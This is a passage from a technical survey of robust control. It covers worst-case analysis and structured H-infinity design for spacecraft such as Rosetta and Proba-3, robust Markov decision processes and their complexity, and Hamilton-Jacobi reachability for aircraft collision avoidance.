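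To see the effect over a whole ascent, Simplício and colleagues put the worst combinations for several performance measures into a nonlinear simulator and held them constant throughout. With wind included, the aerodynamic load left its safety envelope near Mach 3. The real flight stayed close to the nominal simulation, which supports the model, but one near-nominal flight cannot confirm or refute a result about a combination they call extremely unlikely.

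### Robust design with a fixed structure

Ariane 5 adopted H-infinity control after a test flight in 2001. Ganet-Schoeller and colleagues recount that the engineers had to limit their design choices to keep the controller small. Simplifying a large controller afterwards can make it less robust. In *Systematic design methods of robust and structured controllers for satellites*, Falcoz, Pittet and colleagues (2015) tried $\mu$-synthesis on a telecommunications satellite with flexible solar panels, which produced a controller with 75 state variables. Cutting these to the permitted eight reduced the gain margin from 5.3 to 2.9 decibels, when the requirement was 6.

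Structured H-infinity design avoids this step. The engineer fixes the controller's form, such as a few filters with adjustable coefficients, and an optimiser changes the coefficients to reduce the largest weighted norm. Like DK-iteration, the search may stop at a local optimum. On the same satellite, this method produced an eight-state controller with a gain margin of 6.05 decibels.

Airbus used the method to fix the control system of Rosetta, the European Space Agency's comet probe. In 2011 one thruster delivered about 7 per cent less force than expected, and the resulting torque turned the probe far enough to put it into safe mode. All the thrusters had also weakened with age, from 10 newtons to about 7. Airbus designed a new controller for each axis, made of five second-order filters. The engineers used a family of linear models to represent the uncertainties, which included the force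 and alignment of the thrusters. They designed the controller for some of these models, tested it on all of them, added the models on which it performed worst to the design set, and repeated the process.

The final controllers had gain margins of at least 6 decibels and phase margins of about 30 degrees across the family of models. A $\mu$ bound would be stronger, because it also covers the parameter values between the chosen models. On a test bench that ran the flight software, the largest pointing error on the worst axis fell from 3.4 degrees to less than 0.8. The new controllers were uploaded to the probe in May 2014, and telemetry from a 40-minute manoeuvre showed a clear improvement on the same axis.

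In *How We Saved the Rosetta Mission*, Apkarian, Noll and Falcoz credit the design software with rescuing the mission. Apkarian and Noll invented that software, so they are not neutral judges of it. The telemetry supports the narrower conclusion that the new controllers pointed the probe more accurately.

A more recent mission, Proba-3, keeps two spacecraft in formation. Veenman, Serrano Lombillo and Sánchez Maestro, in *Robust Control Design Methodolgy for the 6DOF Flight-Formation of PROBA-3*, linearised the motion at a presumed worst-case orbital rate and reduced a 48-state controller to 21 states. They found that shifts of up to 5 centimetres in the centre of mass badly degraded the controller's performance, and redesigned it with $\mu$-synthesis. In 2025 the spacecraft held formation to within millimetres for several hours, according to ESA's *Proba-3 achieves precise formation flying*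 (2025). The published design was preliminary, so this success is not direct evidence for that controller.

### Random simulation and worst-case search

Before a control law is used in flight, engineers must show that it meets its requirements across the uncertainty set, a process called clearance. The usual tool is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws parameter values at random, simulates each case and counts the failures. If 10,000 independent runs produce no failures, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the probability of failure is below about 0.03 per cent. This figure depends on the assumed distribution of the parameters and does not identify the worst case.

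Random sampling can easily miss the worst case. In the Vega study, the worst case depended mainly on five quantities. If these were independent and spread evenly over their ranges, all five would fall in the worst tenth of their ranges about once in 100,000 draws, so 10,000 draws would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including such a case. Simplício and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of their linear model, and none degraded stability as much as the combination they had found with $\mu$.

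Worst-case search by optimisation looks for the parameters that maximise some simulated quantity, such as the peak load. It simulates one set of parameters and uses the result to choose the next. Unlike $\mu$, it can work directly on the full nonlinear simulator. Any violation it finds is a counterexample in that simulator, but it may miss a worse one. Simplício and colleagues note that such searches usually find violations quickly, but that the results depend heavily on the problem and the algorithm. A search that finds no violation gives no estimate of the probability of failure.

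The safe bound on $\mu$ covers every permitted parameter value, but in the Vega study each bound applied only to the linear model at one frozen instant. The software described in *Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems* (2016) offers two guarantees for a French satellite benchmark, one covering all parameter values and the other covering all but a low-probability subset. Leaving out that subset may be reasonable if engineers have good data on how the parameters vary. The worst-case guarantee is more useful for a new vehicle because it has little flight history.

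### How widely industry uses robust control

In 2018, the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) asked its Industry Committee which control methods had already made a high impact in industry, and which would have a high impact five years later. Most of the committee's roughly 80 members had careers in industry. IFAC (2019) published the results as percentages, without the number of replies.

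| Method | High impact in 2018 | High impact expected in five years |
|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 78% |
| Model predictive control | 62% | 85% |
| Robust control | 26% | 42% |
| Nonlinear control | 21% | 42% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 44% |

About 10 per cent of respondents from the process industries saw a high impact from robust, nonlinear and adaptive control, compared with 30 to 35 per cent of those from aerospace. An earlier survey, from 2014, also ranked PID first and model predictive control second, but it had just 23 respondents, according to Thapliyal.

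PID controllers dominate the process industries because they work reasonably well, are easy to tune and generally need no model of the plant (IEEE Control Systems Society, 2019). The survey measured opinions about impact, and its categories overlap in practice. Model predictive control often chooses the targets for PID controllers, structured H-infinity design can tune their gains, and engineers used $\mu$ to check Vega's controller, which was largely proportional and derivative.

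### When a linear model is enough

One argument for linear theory is that good feedback keeps the plant near its operating point, where the linear model is more accurate. For a pendulum, replacing $\sin\theta$ by $\theta$ causes an error of 0.5 per cent at 10 degrees, 5 per cent at 30 and 57 per cent at 90. An airliner in cruise or a satellite pointing at a star makes only small movements, and the uncertainty set can cover the remaining error.

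But this argument is circular unless someone checks the deviations in the nonlinear model. Adding a constant push $w$ to the earlier loop gives $dx/dt=-2x+x^3+w$. For $w=1$, the linear model predicts that $x$ will settle at 0.5, but starting from zero it settles at 0.62. For $w=1.1$, the linear prediction is 0.55, which seems just as safe, but $x$ grows without limit because the restoring term $2x-x^3$ never exceeds 1.09 for positive $x$.

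Large manoeuvres take the plant far from any single operating point, and fast ones change $\rho$ too quickly for a frozen analysis to be valid. Saturation limits even a perfectly scheduled controller. The benchmark launcher that Ganet-Schoeller and colleagues used can turn its nozzle by at most 6 degrees. If balancing the rocket takes half a degree of nozzle deflection for each degree of angle of attack, no controller can balance it beyond an angle of attack of 12 degrees. *Safety Filter for Rocket Thrust Vector Control* (Gomez, Belfo and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a separate filter to existing controllers to monitor and enforce such flight limits.

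Contact is even harder to represent with a linear model. The floor's force on a robot's foot is zero until the foot touches the floor, then rises steeply. A model linearised with the foot a millimetre above the floor therefore includes no contact force, however small the deviations are.

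## A finite decision process with uncertain transition probabilities

When an adversary picks the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process, the value function is still a list with one number per state. We can compute this list efficiently for many uncertainty sets if the adversary's choices in different states are independent. If the choices are linked, the problem is NP-hard in general.

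### One unknown probability, shared or separate

The three-state example from Grand-Clément's notes shows how much depends on the way the designer draws the uncertainty set. As before, action 1 leads to the good state, the only one that pays, with probability $p$ and action 2 with probability $1-p$, and the process then returns to the start. If the policy chooses action 1 with probability $x$, each departure from the start reaches the good state with probability

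$$q = xp+(1-x)(1-p).$$

Rewards can arrive at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, so the value from the start is $(\beta+\beta^3+\beta^5+\dots)\,q=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta^2}\,q$, or $4.74\,q$ for $\beta=0.9$.

Suppose $p$ may be anything from 0 to 1. A policy that always chooses the same action guarantees nothing, since $p$ may be 0 when that action is 1, or 1 when it is 2. A policy that tosses a fair coin has $q=\tfrac12$ whatever $p$ is, which guarantees 2.37. No policy can guarantee more, because the adversary can set $p=\tfrac12$ and make the two actions equally good.

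Now let each action have its own unknown probability, $p_1$ or $p_2$, in place of $p$. The adversary sets $p_1=0$ and $p_2=1$. Both actions then lead to the bad state, and every policy gets 0.

In both versions the set is s-rectangular, which means that the adversary chooses the transition probabilities out of each state independently of its choices in other states. Only the second version is also (s,a)-rectangular, so that the choices for different actions in the same state are independent too. *Robust Dynamic Programming* (Iyengar, 2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) developed the theory for (s,a)-rectangular sets. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) extended it to s-rectangular sets. The table gives the robust value from the start state and a policy that achieves it.

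| Range of $p$ | One $p$ for both actions | A separate $p$ for each action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 2.84 (action 1) | 2.84 (action 1) |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 2.37 (equal mix) | 1.42 (action 1) |
| 0 to 1 | 2.37 (equal mix) | 0 (any policy) |

With a shared $p$, randomising helps only if the range includes values both above and below one half, so that neither action is always better. It never helps when the probabilities are separate, because the guarantee of a mixture is the average of the guarantees of its actions. Grand-Clément points out that a medical policy that picks treatments at random would be hard to explain to practitioners, so randomising may be unwelcome even where it helps.

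The appropriate set depends on the source of the uncertainty. If one physical cause determines the outcome of both actions, letting their probabilities vary separately protects against plants that cannot occur, as the unstructured error block did in H-infinity design. If the designer estimated each action's probabilities from its own experiments, a separate set for each action makes sense.

Even natural uncertainty sets can give pessimistic guarantees when there are many of them. A robust policy achieves at least its guaranteed value if the uncertainty set contains the true model. Suppose a designer with 1,000 state-action pairs uses one confidence interval per pair and wants all the intervals to contain the true probabilities with 95 per cent confidence. One simple way to ensure this is to let each interval miss at most once in 20,000 times, which makes the intervals about twice as wide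 as ordinary 95 per cent intervals. The adversary then sets all 1,000 probabilities to their worst ends at once, although independent estimation errors would almost never line up like that.

### What a policy could learn

The coin-tossing policy never uses what it has seen. If $p$ can only be 0 or 1, this is a serious waste. The policy can toss a coin on the first departure, see where the chosen action leads, and know from then on which action reaches the good state. That guarantees

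$$\beta\Bigl(\frac12+\frac{\beta^2}{1-\beta^2}\Bigr)\approx 4.29$$

instead of 2.37. Grand-Clément uses this example to show that an optimal robust policy may need memory, even when the set is s-rectangular. Memory cannot raise the guarantee if the set is also closed and convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Here the mixtures include $p=\tfrac12$, at which there is nothing useful to learn.

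But memory can still help. Suppose $p$ may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. After the first departure, the same policy settles on action 1 with probability $p$ and on action 2 with probability $1-p$, so it reaches the good state with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$ each time. This is never below one half, so the policy also guarantees 2.37. If $p$ is 0.9, it earns 3.60 on average, while coin-tossing still earns 2.37. The two policies are equal under the worst-case objective, so a designer who looks only at the guarantee could easily choose the worse one.

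### The robust Bellman equation

For an (s,a)-rectangular set, let $\mathcal P_{sa}$ contain the permitted distributions of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. The robust values satisfy

$$v(s)=\max_a\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\;\sum_{s'}P(s')\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\beta\,v(s')\bigr].$$

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with an inner minimisation over the adversary's choices. For an s-rectangular set, the policy first chooses a probability $\pi(a)$ for each action, and the adversary then chooses the distributions for all actions together:

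$$v(s)=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P_s}\;\sum_a\pi(a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid a)\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\beta\,v(s')\bigr].$$

Both equations have exactly one solution, for the same reason as before. Suppose two guesses at the value function differ by at most $d$ in any state. For a fixed policy and a fixed distribution, the right-hand sides differ by at most $\beta d$, because averaging cannot enlarge a difference. If two functions differ by at most $\beta d$ everywhere, so do their minima and their maxima. Each pass through the equation therefore multiplies the distance between the guesses by at most $\beta$, and repeated passes converge to a single solution.

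This argument holds without rectangularity, but rectangularity ensures that the solution equals the robust value. The minimisation selects a worst distribution for each state separately, and in a rectangular set these choices always combine into one permitted model. Without rectangularity, the combination may not belong to the set, and the equation then describes an adversary with more freedom than the designer intended.

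### Robust value iteration

The equation leads directly to an algorithm. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, its steps are:

1. Start with any guess $v$, such as zero in every state.
2. For each state and action, find the permitted distribution with the lowest average of $r(s,a,s')+\beta v(s')$.
3. In each state, take the action for which this lowest average is highest, and make that number the new $v(s)$.
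4. Stop when no value has changed by more than $(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon$. Every value is then within $\varepsilon$ of the true robust value.

For $\beta=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the computer stops once every value changes by less than 0.001 in an iteration. A policy that takes the best action according to these values loses at most 0.18 compared with the optimal robust policy.

In the three-state example with $p$ between 0.6 and 0.9, the good state always has the higher value, so the adversary picks 0.6 for action 1 in every pass. With all values initially zero, the start state's value is 0 after the first pass, 0.54 after the second and third, and 0.98 after the fourth. The values converge to 2.84 for the start state, 3.56 for the good state and 2.56 for the bad state.

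Only step 2 is new work, and it may itself be an optimisation problem with many variables, though for interval sets sorting is enough. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_{\infty}$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for $L_\infty$ sets, in which each probability may differ from its estimate by at most a fixed amount. The method sorts the possible next states by value, then moves probability from the best state to the worst until one of them reaches its limit. It replaces that state with the next one inward in the order and continues until the two positions meet.

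Suppose four next states have values 10, 8, 5 and 1 and estimated probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20, each of which may be wrong by up to 0.10. The adversary first moves all 0.05 from the best state to the worst. It then moves 0.05 from the second state to the worst, which reaches its limit of 0.30. The second state can lose another 0.05, which goes to the third. The final probabilities are 0, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, and the average value falls from 5.80 to 4.85. Sorting $n$ next states by value takes time of order $n\log n$, so a robust pass takes little longer than an ordinary one.

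For s-rectangular sets, step 2 is harder because the policy's best mixture of actions and the adversary's reply depend on each other, so the computer has to solve a small game in each state.

### Games in turns and at the same time

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. In these games, two players choose actions in each state, and their joint choice determines the payoff and the probabilities of the next state. Satia and Lave noticed the connection to decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities in 1973, in what Grand-Clément identifies as the first paper on robust MDPs.

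An (s,a)-rectangular problem corresponds to a game in which the players take turns. The decision maker picks an action, then the adversary sees it and picks the transition distribution. Because the adversary responds to the actual action, the decision maker gains nothing by randomizing. In the s-rectangular case, the two players choose simultaneously, as in rock-paper-scissors, so randomizing can help.

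In the cruise-control example, an adversary who could reset the car's mass at every instant led to a more pessimistic guarantee than one who chose it once. For closed, convex s-rectangular sets, an adversary who can change the transition probabilities over time is no stronger than one who must fix them at the start, because an optimal adversary can use the same distributions on every visit to a state. The guarantee may still be too pessimistic, because a rectangular set lets the adversary choose the distributions for each state separately, and many of the resulting combinations may be impossible in the real system.

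### Errors that several states share

The Bellman equation can give too low a worst-case value when one unknown number affects two states. Suppose a farmer's harvest succeeds if it rains in the first week and stays dry in the second. The chance of rain is $p$ in both weeks, independently, and the farmer knows only that $p$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The harvest succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at least 0.16. The Bellman equation works backwards from the second week, where the worst case is $p=0.8$ and the chance of success is 0.2. In the first week the worst case is $p=0.2$, so the result is $0.2\times0.2=0.04$. This is a quarter of the correct value, because the equation uses a different $p$ for each week when $p$ is the same in both.

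Shared errors also undermine the principle that the best action depends only on the present state. Grand-Clément gives a one-step example with two states, A and B, that share an unknown $p$ between 0 and 1. In state A, the best action has an expected reward of $1-p$. In state B, the decision maker can pass and receive 0, or place a bet with an expected reward of $2p-1$. If the process is certain to start in B, passing is best because the bet could lose 1.

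Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the process starts in A or B. A policy that always passes in B guarantees 0, because $p$ may be 1. If the policy bets half of the time in B, the overall average is

$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14,$$

whatever $p$ is. The bet works as insurance, since it pays well exactly when A pays badly. The right action in B therefore depends on whether the process might have started in A, and no list with one number per state contains that information.

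These failures extend beyond the examples. Grand-Clément proves that, for a closed and convex set, the robust Bellman equation gives the correct value for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular. A particular problem with shared errors may still be easy, but no method based on this equation can work for every such problem.

Computing the worst case can be NP-hard when the uncertainty set links the probabilities at different states, even if there are no decisions to make. Take $n$ towns joined by some roads, and let an adversary choose the probabilities with which a traveller moves from each town to the next. The traveller earns 1 on every visit to the first town, including at the start, and the adversary tries to minimize the expected discounted reward, with discount factor $\beta$. The probabilities out of each town must add up to 1. The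 set also requires the probabilities into each town to add up to 1, which links the choices at different towns. Under this condition, the average time between visits to the first town is at most $n$ steps. The reward is therefore at least $1/(1-\beta^n)$, which is about 2.91 for four towns and $\beta=0.9$, and it equals this bound only if the traveller returns after exactly $n$ steps every time. The adversary can arrange this exactly when some route visits every town once and returns to the start. Computing the worst case therefore reveals whether such a route exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. The set is convex and its constraints are linear, so the difficulty comes from the link between towns.

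A designer with a coupled set can enlarge it to the smallest rectangular set that contains it and solve the problem for that larger set. The result is a safe lower bound on the true robust value, like the farmer's 0.04, but it may be far below that value.

### Exact solutions and the results of 2026

Value iteration can get as close as we like to the exact values but may never reach them. Exact values matter for theory and when a decision depends on whether the guarantee meets a precise threshold. The usual exact method is robust policy iteration, which computes a policy's worst-case value function, switches to a better action in each state where one exists, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

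Researchers have long wanted to know whether this method is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations grows polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities have. Yinyu Ye proved this in 2011 for ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor, and Hansen and colleagues extended the proof to turn-based games in 2013. Their result does not carry over directly to $L_\infty$ sets. Converting such a set into a game with finitely many moves would make each of its corners a move for the adversary, and a single action with 20 equally likely next states and a small permitted error has 184,756 corners.

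Asadi and colleagues solved the problem for (s,a)-rectangular $L_\infty$ sets with a fixed discount factor. Their proof tracks how much probability the adversary moves between pairs of states, rather than counting corners, and shows that the method can't keep making such changes for long. Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini, later strengthened one of the results the proof uses.

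A second team with some of the same members, Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*, lowered the bound and added $L_1$ sets, which limit the total change in all the probabilities together. For other whole-number values of $p$, they found an obstacle. An $L_2$ set, for instance, is a ball around the estimated distribution. If the ball is small enough to keep all probabilities positive, its worst average is

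$$\bar v-\delta\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\bigl(v(s')-m\bigr)^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the radius, $\bar v$ the average value under the estimate and $m$ the plain mean of the values. The answer can therefore contain a sum of many square roots. Comparing such a sum with a whole number sounds easy, but the two may agree to a great many digits, and nobody has found a polynomial-time method that always settles the comparison. The question has been open since 1976. Asadi and colleagues proved that even evaluating a fixed policy under $L_p$ sets is at least as hard as the corresponding problem with $p$-th roots. This is not a proof of NP-hardness, and it does not affect approximate answers.

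Two other papers cover sets described by linear inequalities. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* proves that for (s,a)-rectangular sets of this kind, robust policy iteration takes polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, obtained strongly polynomial bounds for three further types of set:

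- intervals with a different range for each probability;
- weighted $L_1$ sets, in which changes to some probabilities count for more than others;
- Wasserstein sets, which limit how much probability moves and how far, given a distance between states.

Zhong and Ye also showed that a single linear program can represent the whole problem exactly. An earlier formulation in Grand-Clément's notes needs a separate group of variables for every deterministic policy, or about 3.5 billion groups for 20 states with three actions each. Their program instead encodes the successive steps of policy iteration, and its size grows only polynomially.

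All these positive results assume (s,a)-rectangularity and a fixed discount factor. Fixing the discount factor matters because the bounds grow quickly as it approaches 1. The bound on the number of policy changes includes the factor $\log(1-\beta)/\log\beta$, which is about 22 for $\beta=0.9$, 458 for 0.99 and 6,900 for 0.999. If the discount factor is part of the input, a polynomial-time method for these robust MDPs would also solve parity games, a class of two-player graph games with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

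For s-rectangular sets, the exact optimal policy can involve irrational probabilities. Grand-Clément describes an instance with two states, two actions and discount factor $\tfrac12$ in which the only optimal stationary policy chooses the first action with probability $\sqrt3-1$. No linear program with rational data can produce that number directly. Approximate value iteration is still practical, because each pass solves only one small convex problem per state.

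### More states than a table can hold

Computation that grows polynomially with the number of states is practical only if there are not too many states. The machine with ten components, each in one of ten conditions, has ten billion states, too many for any method that visits every one. Problems of this size need some structure that describes many states at once.

A factored model describes each component separately. A full table of the machine's transition probabilities for one action has $10^{20}$ entries. If a component's next condition depends only on its own present condition and that of one neighbour, ten small tables with 1,000 entries each are enough. The designer then has far fewer probabilities to estimate and can define an uncertainty set for each small table. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, show that using a factored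 model can greatly reduce the data needed for a given guarantee. They assume that the uncertainties of different components are independent.

A model with a short description can still have a long value function. If each component evolves on its own, has its own action and uncertainty set, and adds its own reward to the total, the robust value is a sum $v_1(s_1)+\dots+v_{10}(s_{10})$, because each component's expected value depends only on its own transition probabilities. A hundred numbers then replace ten billion. If a single repair crew has to choose which component to visit, the best choice depends on the condition of all ten, and the sum is no longer exact. The same happens when neighbouring components affect each other, because their influence spreads further at every step. Delgado, Sanner and de Barros (2011), in *Efficient solutions to factored MDPs with imprecise transition probabilities*,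 store the value function as a diagram that merges states with equal values, which saves a lot only if many states have the same value.

Another kind of structure limits the adversary. In an r-rectangular set, the process moves according to one of $r$ shared distributions $w_1,\dots,w_r$, and the present state and action determine the known probability $u_{sa}(i)$ of using each one. Only the shared distributions are uncertain, and the adversary chooses each from its own set. If the reward $r(s,a)$ does not depend on the next state, the robust values satisfy

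$$v(s)=\max_a\Bigl[r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,c_i\Bigr],\qquad c_i=\min_{w_i}\sum_{s'}w_i(s')\,v(s').$$

The $r$ numbers $c_i$ thus determine the whole value function, although computing each one may still involve a sum over every state.

This set is not rectangular in the original sense, because the same $w_i$ affects many states. Dynamic programming still works because the same choice of $w_i$, the one with the lowest average future value, is worst for all those states. If rewards depend on the next state, the worst choice may differ between states. Grand-Clément shows that the worst case is then NP-hard to compute even for $r=1$, with a proof found with ChatGPT's help.

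When no exact structure is available, designers can approximate the value function by a weighted sum of chosen features,

$$v(s)\approx\theta_1\phi_1(s)+\dots+\theta_k\phi_k(s).$$

A feature might be the number of worn components or the age of the oldest one. Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, combined such features with robust dynamic programming and tested the method on an option-pricing problem. Their method applies the robust Bellman equation at states from simulated runs and fits the weights $\theta$ to the results by least squares. The number of unknowns is $k$, regardless of the number of states.

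The fitting step can destroy convergence. The robust Bellman update shrinks the largest error in any state, but least squares reduces an average error and may increase the largest one. Alternating between the two can make the weights grow without limit. To rule this out for a fixed policy, Tamar and colleagues assume that for some $\kappa<1$,

$$\beta\,P(s'\mid s)\;\le\;\kappa\,\hat P(s'\mid s)$$

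for every permitted model $P$, where $\hat P$ is the model that generates the simulated runs. Under this condition, the update also shrinks the average error, by a factor of at least $1/\kappa$. The final error is then at most $1/(1-\kappa)$ times that of the best possible fit.

The condition allows little uncertainty. With $\beta=0.9$, no transition may be more than about 11 per cent likelier in the worst case than in the simulation, so a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.55 but not to 0.60. With $\beta=0.99$, the limit is about 1 per cent. The uncertainty set cannot include a failure that never occurs in the simulated model. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for convergence, so the method may still converge without it. The proof also assumes that the features are fixed in advance, so it does not cover deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns them.

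Even a converged approximation may overestimate the worst-case value in some states, so it is not automatically a guarantee. A designer can confirm that it is a safe bound by checking that in every state $v(s)$ is no larger than the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation for the chosen policy. If so, repeated updates never lower $v$, and they converge to the policy's true worst-case value, which is therefore at least $v$. For the ten-component machine, this means checking ten billion inequalities, unless the features and the model have enough structure that many can be checked together.

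## Two aircraft avoiding collision

For a nonlinear plant with continuous states, engineers usually have to compute the worst case on a grid, which is practical only for a few state variables. The standard example is a game between two aircraft, one of which tries to cause a collision. In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) proved that the solution of one partial differential equation gives exactly the states from which that aircraft can force a collision.

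### The pursuit game

Both aircraft fly in a horizontal plane at constant speed and control only their turn rates. The evader is the controller and chooses the turn rate $a$. The pursuer is the adversary and chooses $b$. Each aircraft has two position coordinates and a heading, which makes six state variables, but a collision depends only on where the aircraft are relative to each other. Seen from the evader, the pursuer is $x_1$ ahead and $x_2$ to the left, and its heading differs by the angle $x_3$. If both fly at speed $v$, these three variables obey

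$$\dot x_1=-v+v\cos x_3+a\,x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=v\sin x_3-a\,x_1,\qquad \dot x_3=b-a.$$

The terms $a\,x_2$ and $-a\,x_1$ appear because the whole scene rotates around the evader when it turns. Mitchell (2004), in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*, uses a speed of 5, turn rates between $-1$ and 1, and a collision radius of 5. We can read these as metres, seconds and radians. Let

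$$g(x)=\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}-5,$$

so that the aircraft have collided when $g\le0$.

An evader that is safe against this pursuer is safe against anything the other aircraft might do within its speed and turning limits, including the maneuvers of a real pilot who is not trying to collide.

### One short step of the game

Let $V(x,\tau)$ be the lowest value $g$ reaches during the next $\tau$ seconds if the evader does its best to keep that value high and the pursuer does its best to make it low. With no time left, $V(x,0)=g(x)$.

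Suppose we know $V$ for $\tau$ seconds and want it for $\tau+h$, where $h$ is very short. During the extra time the state moves by about $h f(x,a,b)$, where $f$ stands for the right-hand sides above. If we looked only at the end of the game, an evader could fly through the collision zone, come out on the other side and count as safe. Mitchell and colleagues prevent this by letting the pursuer slow the game down or freeze it. Let $s$ be the speed of the game, from 0 for frozen to 1 for normal. Then

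$$V(x,\tau+h)\approx\max_a\min_{b,\,s}V\bigl(x+s\,h f(x,a,b),\tau\bigr)\approx V(x,\tau)+h\min\{0,\,H(x,\nabla V)\},$$

$$H(x,p)=\max_a\min_b\;p^{\mathsf T}f(x,a,b).$$

Subtracting $V(x,\tau)$, dividing by $h$ and letting $h$ shrink to zero gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs (HJI) equation,

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\tau}=\min\{0,\,H(x,\nabla V)\},\qquad V(x,0)=g(x).$$

This equation is the continuous counterpart of the robust Bellman equation. The zero comes from the pursuer's option to freeze the game, and it ensures that $V$ never rises as the pursuer gets more time.

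In this game each turn rate multiplies its own expression, so we can find the best choices by inspection:

$$H=v\bigl[p_1(\cos x_3-1)+p_2\sin x_3\bigr]+\bigl|p_1x_2-p_2x_1-p_3\bigr|-|p_3|.$$

If the pursuer is 8 metres straight ahead and flying towards the evader, then $g=3$, its gradient is $(1,0,0)$, and $H=-10$, because the aircraft approach each other at 10 metres per second. After a step of 0.1 seconds, $V$ has fallen from 3 to about 2. Both turning terms are zero in the first step, since a turn does not change the distance immediately. They matter in later steps, once $V$ also depends on the heading. If the pursuer is directly behind the evader with the same heading, $H=0$ in the first step, because the aircraft are equally fast and the distance between them stays constant.

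### Who knows what

The order of the maximum and minimum in $H$ means that the pursuer sees the evader's current turn rate before choosing its own. Mitchell and colleagues call the pursuer's plan a nonanticipative strategy because it can respond to the evader's past and current actions, but not its future ones.

The order in which the two aircraft choose their inputs makes no difference, because $a$ and $b$ appear in separate terms. It would matter if, for example, the distance grew at the rate $(a-b)^2$. A pursuer who sees $a$ could then copy it and hold the rate at zero, but one who has to commit first could do no better than $b=0$, which lets the evader get a rate of 1 by turning fully either way. When the order matters, Mitchell and colleagues give the advantage to the adversary, so any error makes the set of dangerous states too large rather than too small.

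The adversary's input can also represent wind or an uncertain parameter. If the parameter is actually constant, the result is pessimistic for the same reason as with the car's mass.

### The tube and the safe action

The backward reachable tube is the set of states with $V(x,\tau)\le0$, from which the pursuer can force a collision within $\tau$ seconds. For Mitchell's parameters it stops growing after about 2.6 seconds, so the final tube contains every state from which the pursuer can force a collision, however long the game lasts. It extends well ahead of the evader but not far behind it.

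The gradient of $V$ also determines the safe action. The evader turns left as hard as possible if $p_1x_2-p_2x_1-p_3$ is positive and right as hard as possible if it is negative. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin et al., 2026) uses the fact that optimal actions lie at their limits whenever the inputs enter the dynamics linearly and each has its own fixed range. An ordinary controller can fly the aircraft while $V$ is well above zero, and a safety filter takes over with the hard turn when the state reaches the edge of the tube. Inside the tube, no turn guarantees escape, although the other aircraft's pilot may not make the turns that would cause a collision.

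Mitchell and colleagues applied the game to recorded high-altitude traffic over northern California and Nevada, where controllers must keep aircraft more than five nautical miles apart. They computed tubes in advance for realistic speeds and turn rates, then checked whether either aircraft of a pair was inside the other's tube. In about 1,600 examples, the method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. In one case, a flight from Anchorage to Los Angeles entered the tube of a flight arriving in San Francisco, and the controller resolved the conflict by ordering the San Francisco flight to descend. These results suggest that the simple model suits high-altitude traffic without being too cautious. They provide little evidence about the worst-case guarantee, because none of the recorded aircraft was trying to collide.

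### Kinks in the value function

The derivation assumed that $V$ has a gradient everywhere, but often it does not, even when the dynamics and $g$ are smooth. A kink can form where two plans, such as turning left and turning right, are equally good, because the better plan changes as the position crosses that point.

A simpler game shows why this is a problem. A trolley stands at $x$ between walls at $-1$ and 1, and an adversary can push it either way at a speed of up to 1. Let $T(x)$ be the time the adversary needs to reach a wall. It satisfies

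$$|T'(x)|=1,\qquad T(-1)=T(1)=0.$$

The correct answer is $T=1-|x|$, which has a corner in the middle. No smooth function satisfies the equation everywhere, because a smooth function that is zero at both walls must be flat somewhere between them. But if we ignore corners, there are too many solutions. For example, the zigzag $T=\min(|x|,\,1-|x|)$ also has slope 1 or $-1$ except at its corners, but it gives a time of zero in the middle of the room, where the trolley has not yet reached a wall.

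A viscosity solution $T$ is tested at each corner by comparing it with smooth functions that touch it there. Functions that touch from above must have slopes of size at most 1, and functions that touch from below must have slopes of size at least 1. At the peak of $1-|x|$, functions touching from above have slopes between $-1$ and 1, and no smooth function can touch from below, so the correct answer passes. At the zigzag's lowest corner, a flat line touches from below, so the zigzag fails. The name comes from another way to select the same solution, by adding a small smoothing term, similar to viscosity in a fluid, and letting it shrink to zero.

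Mitchell and colleagues' theorem therefore refers to the viscosity solution of the HJI equation, which is unique and continuous. Numerical methods can also be inaccurate near a kink, because a slope computed from points on both sides may be wrong for either side. Mitchell's program estimates the slope from several sets of neighbouring points and gives most weight to the estimates from sets where the solution is smoothest.

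### What is lost without linearity

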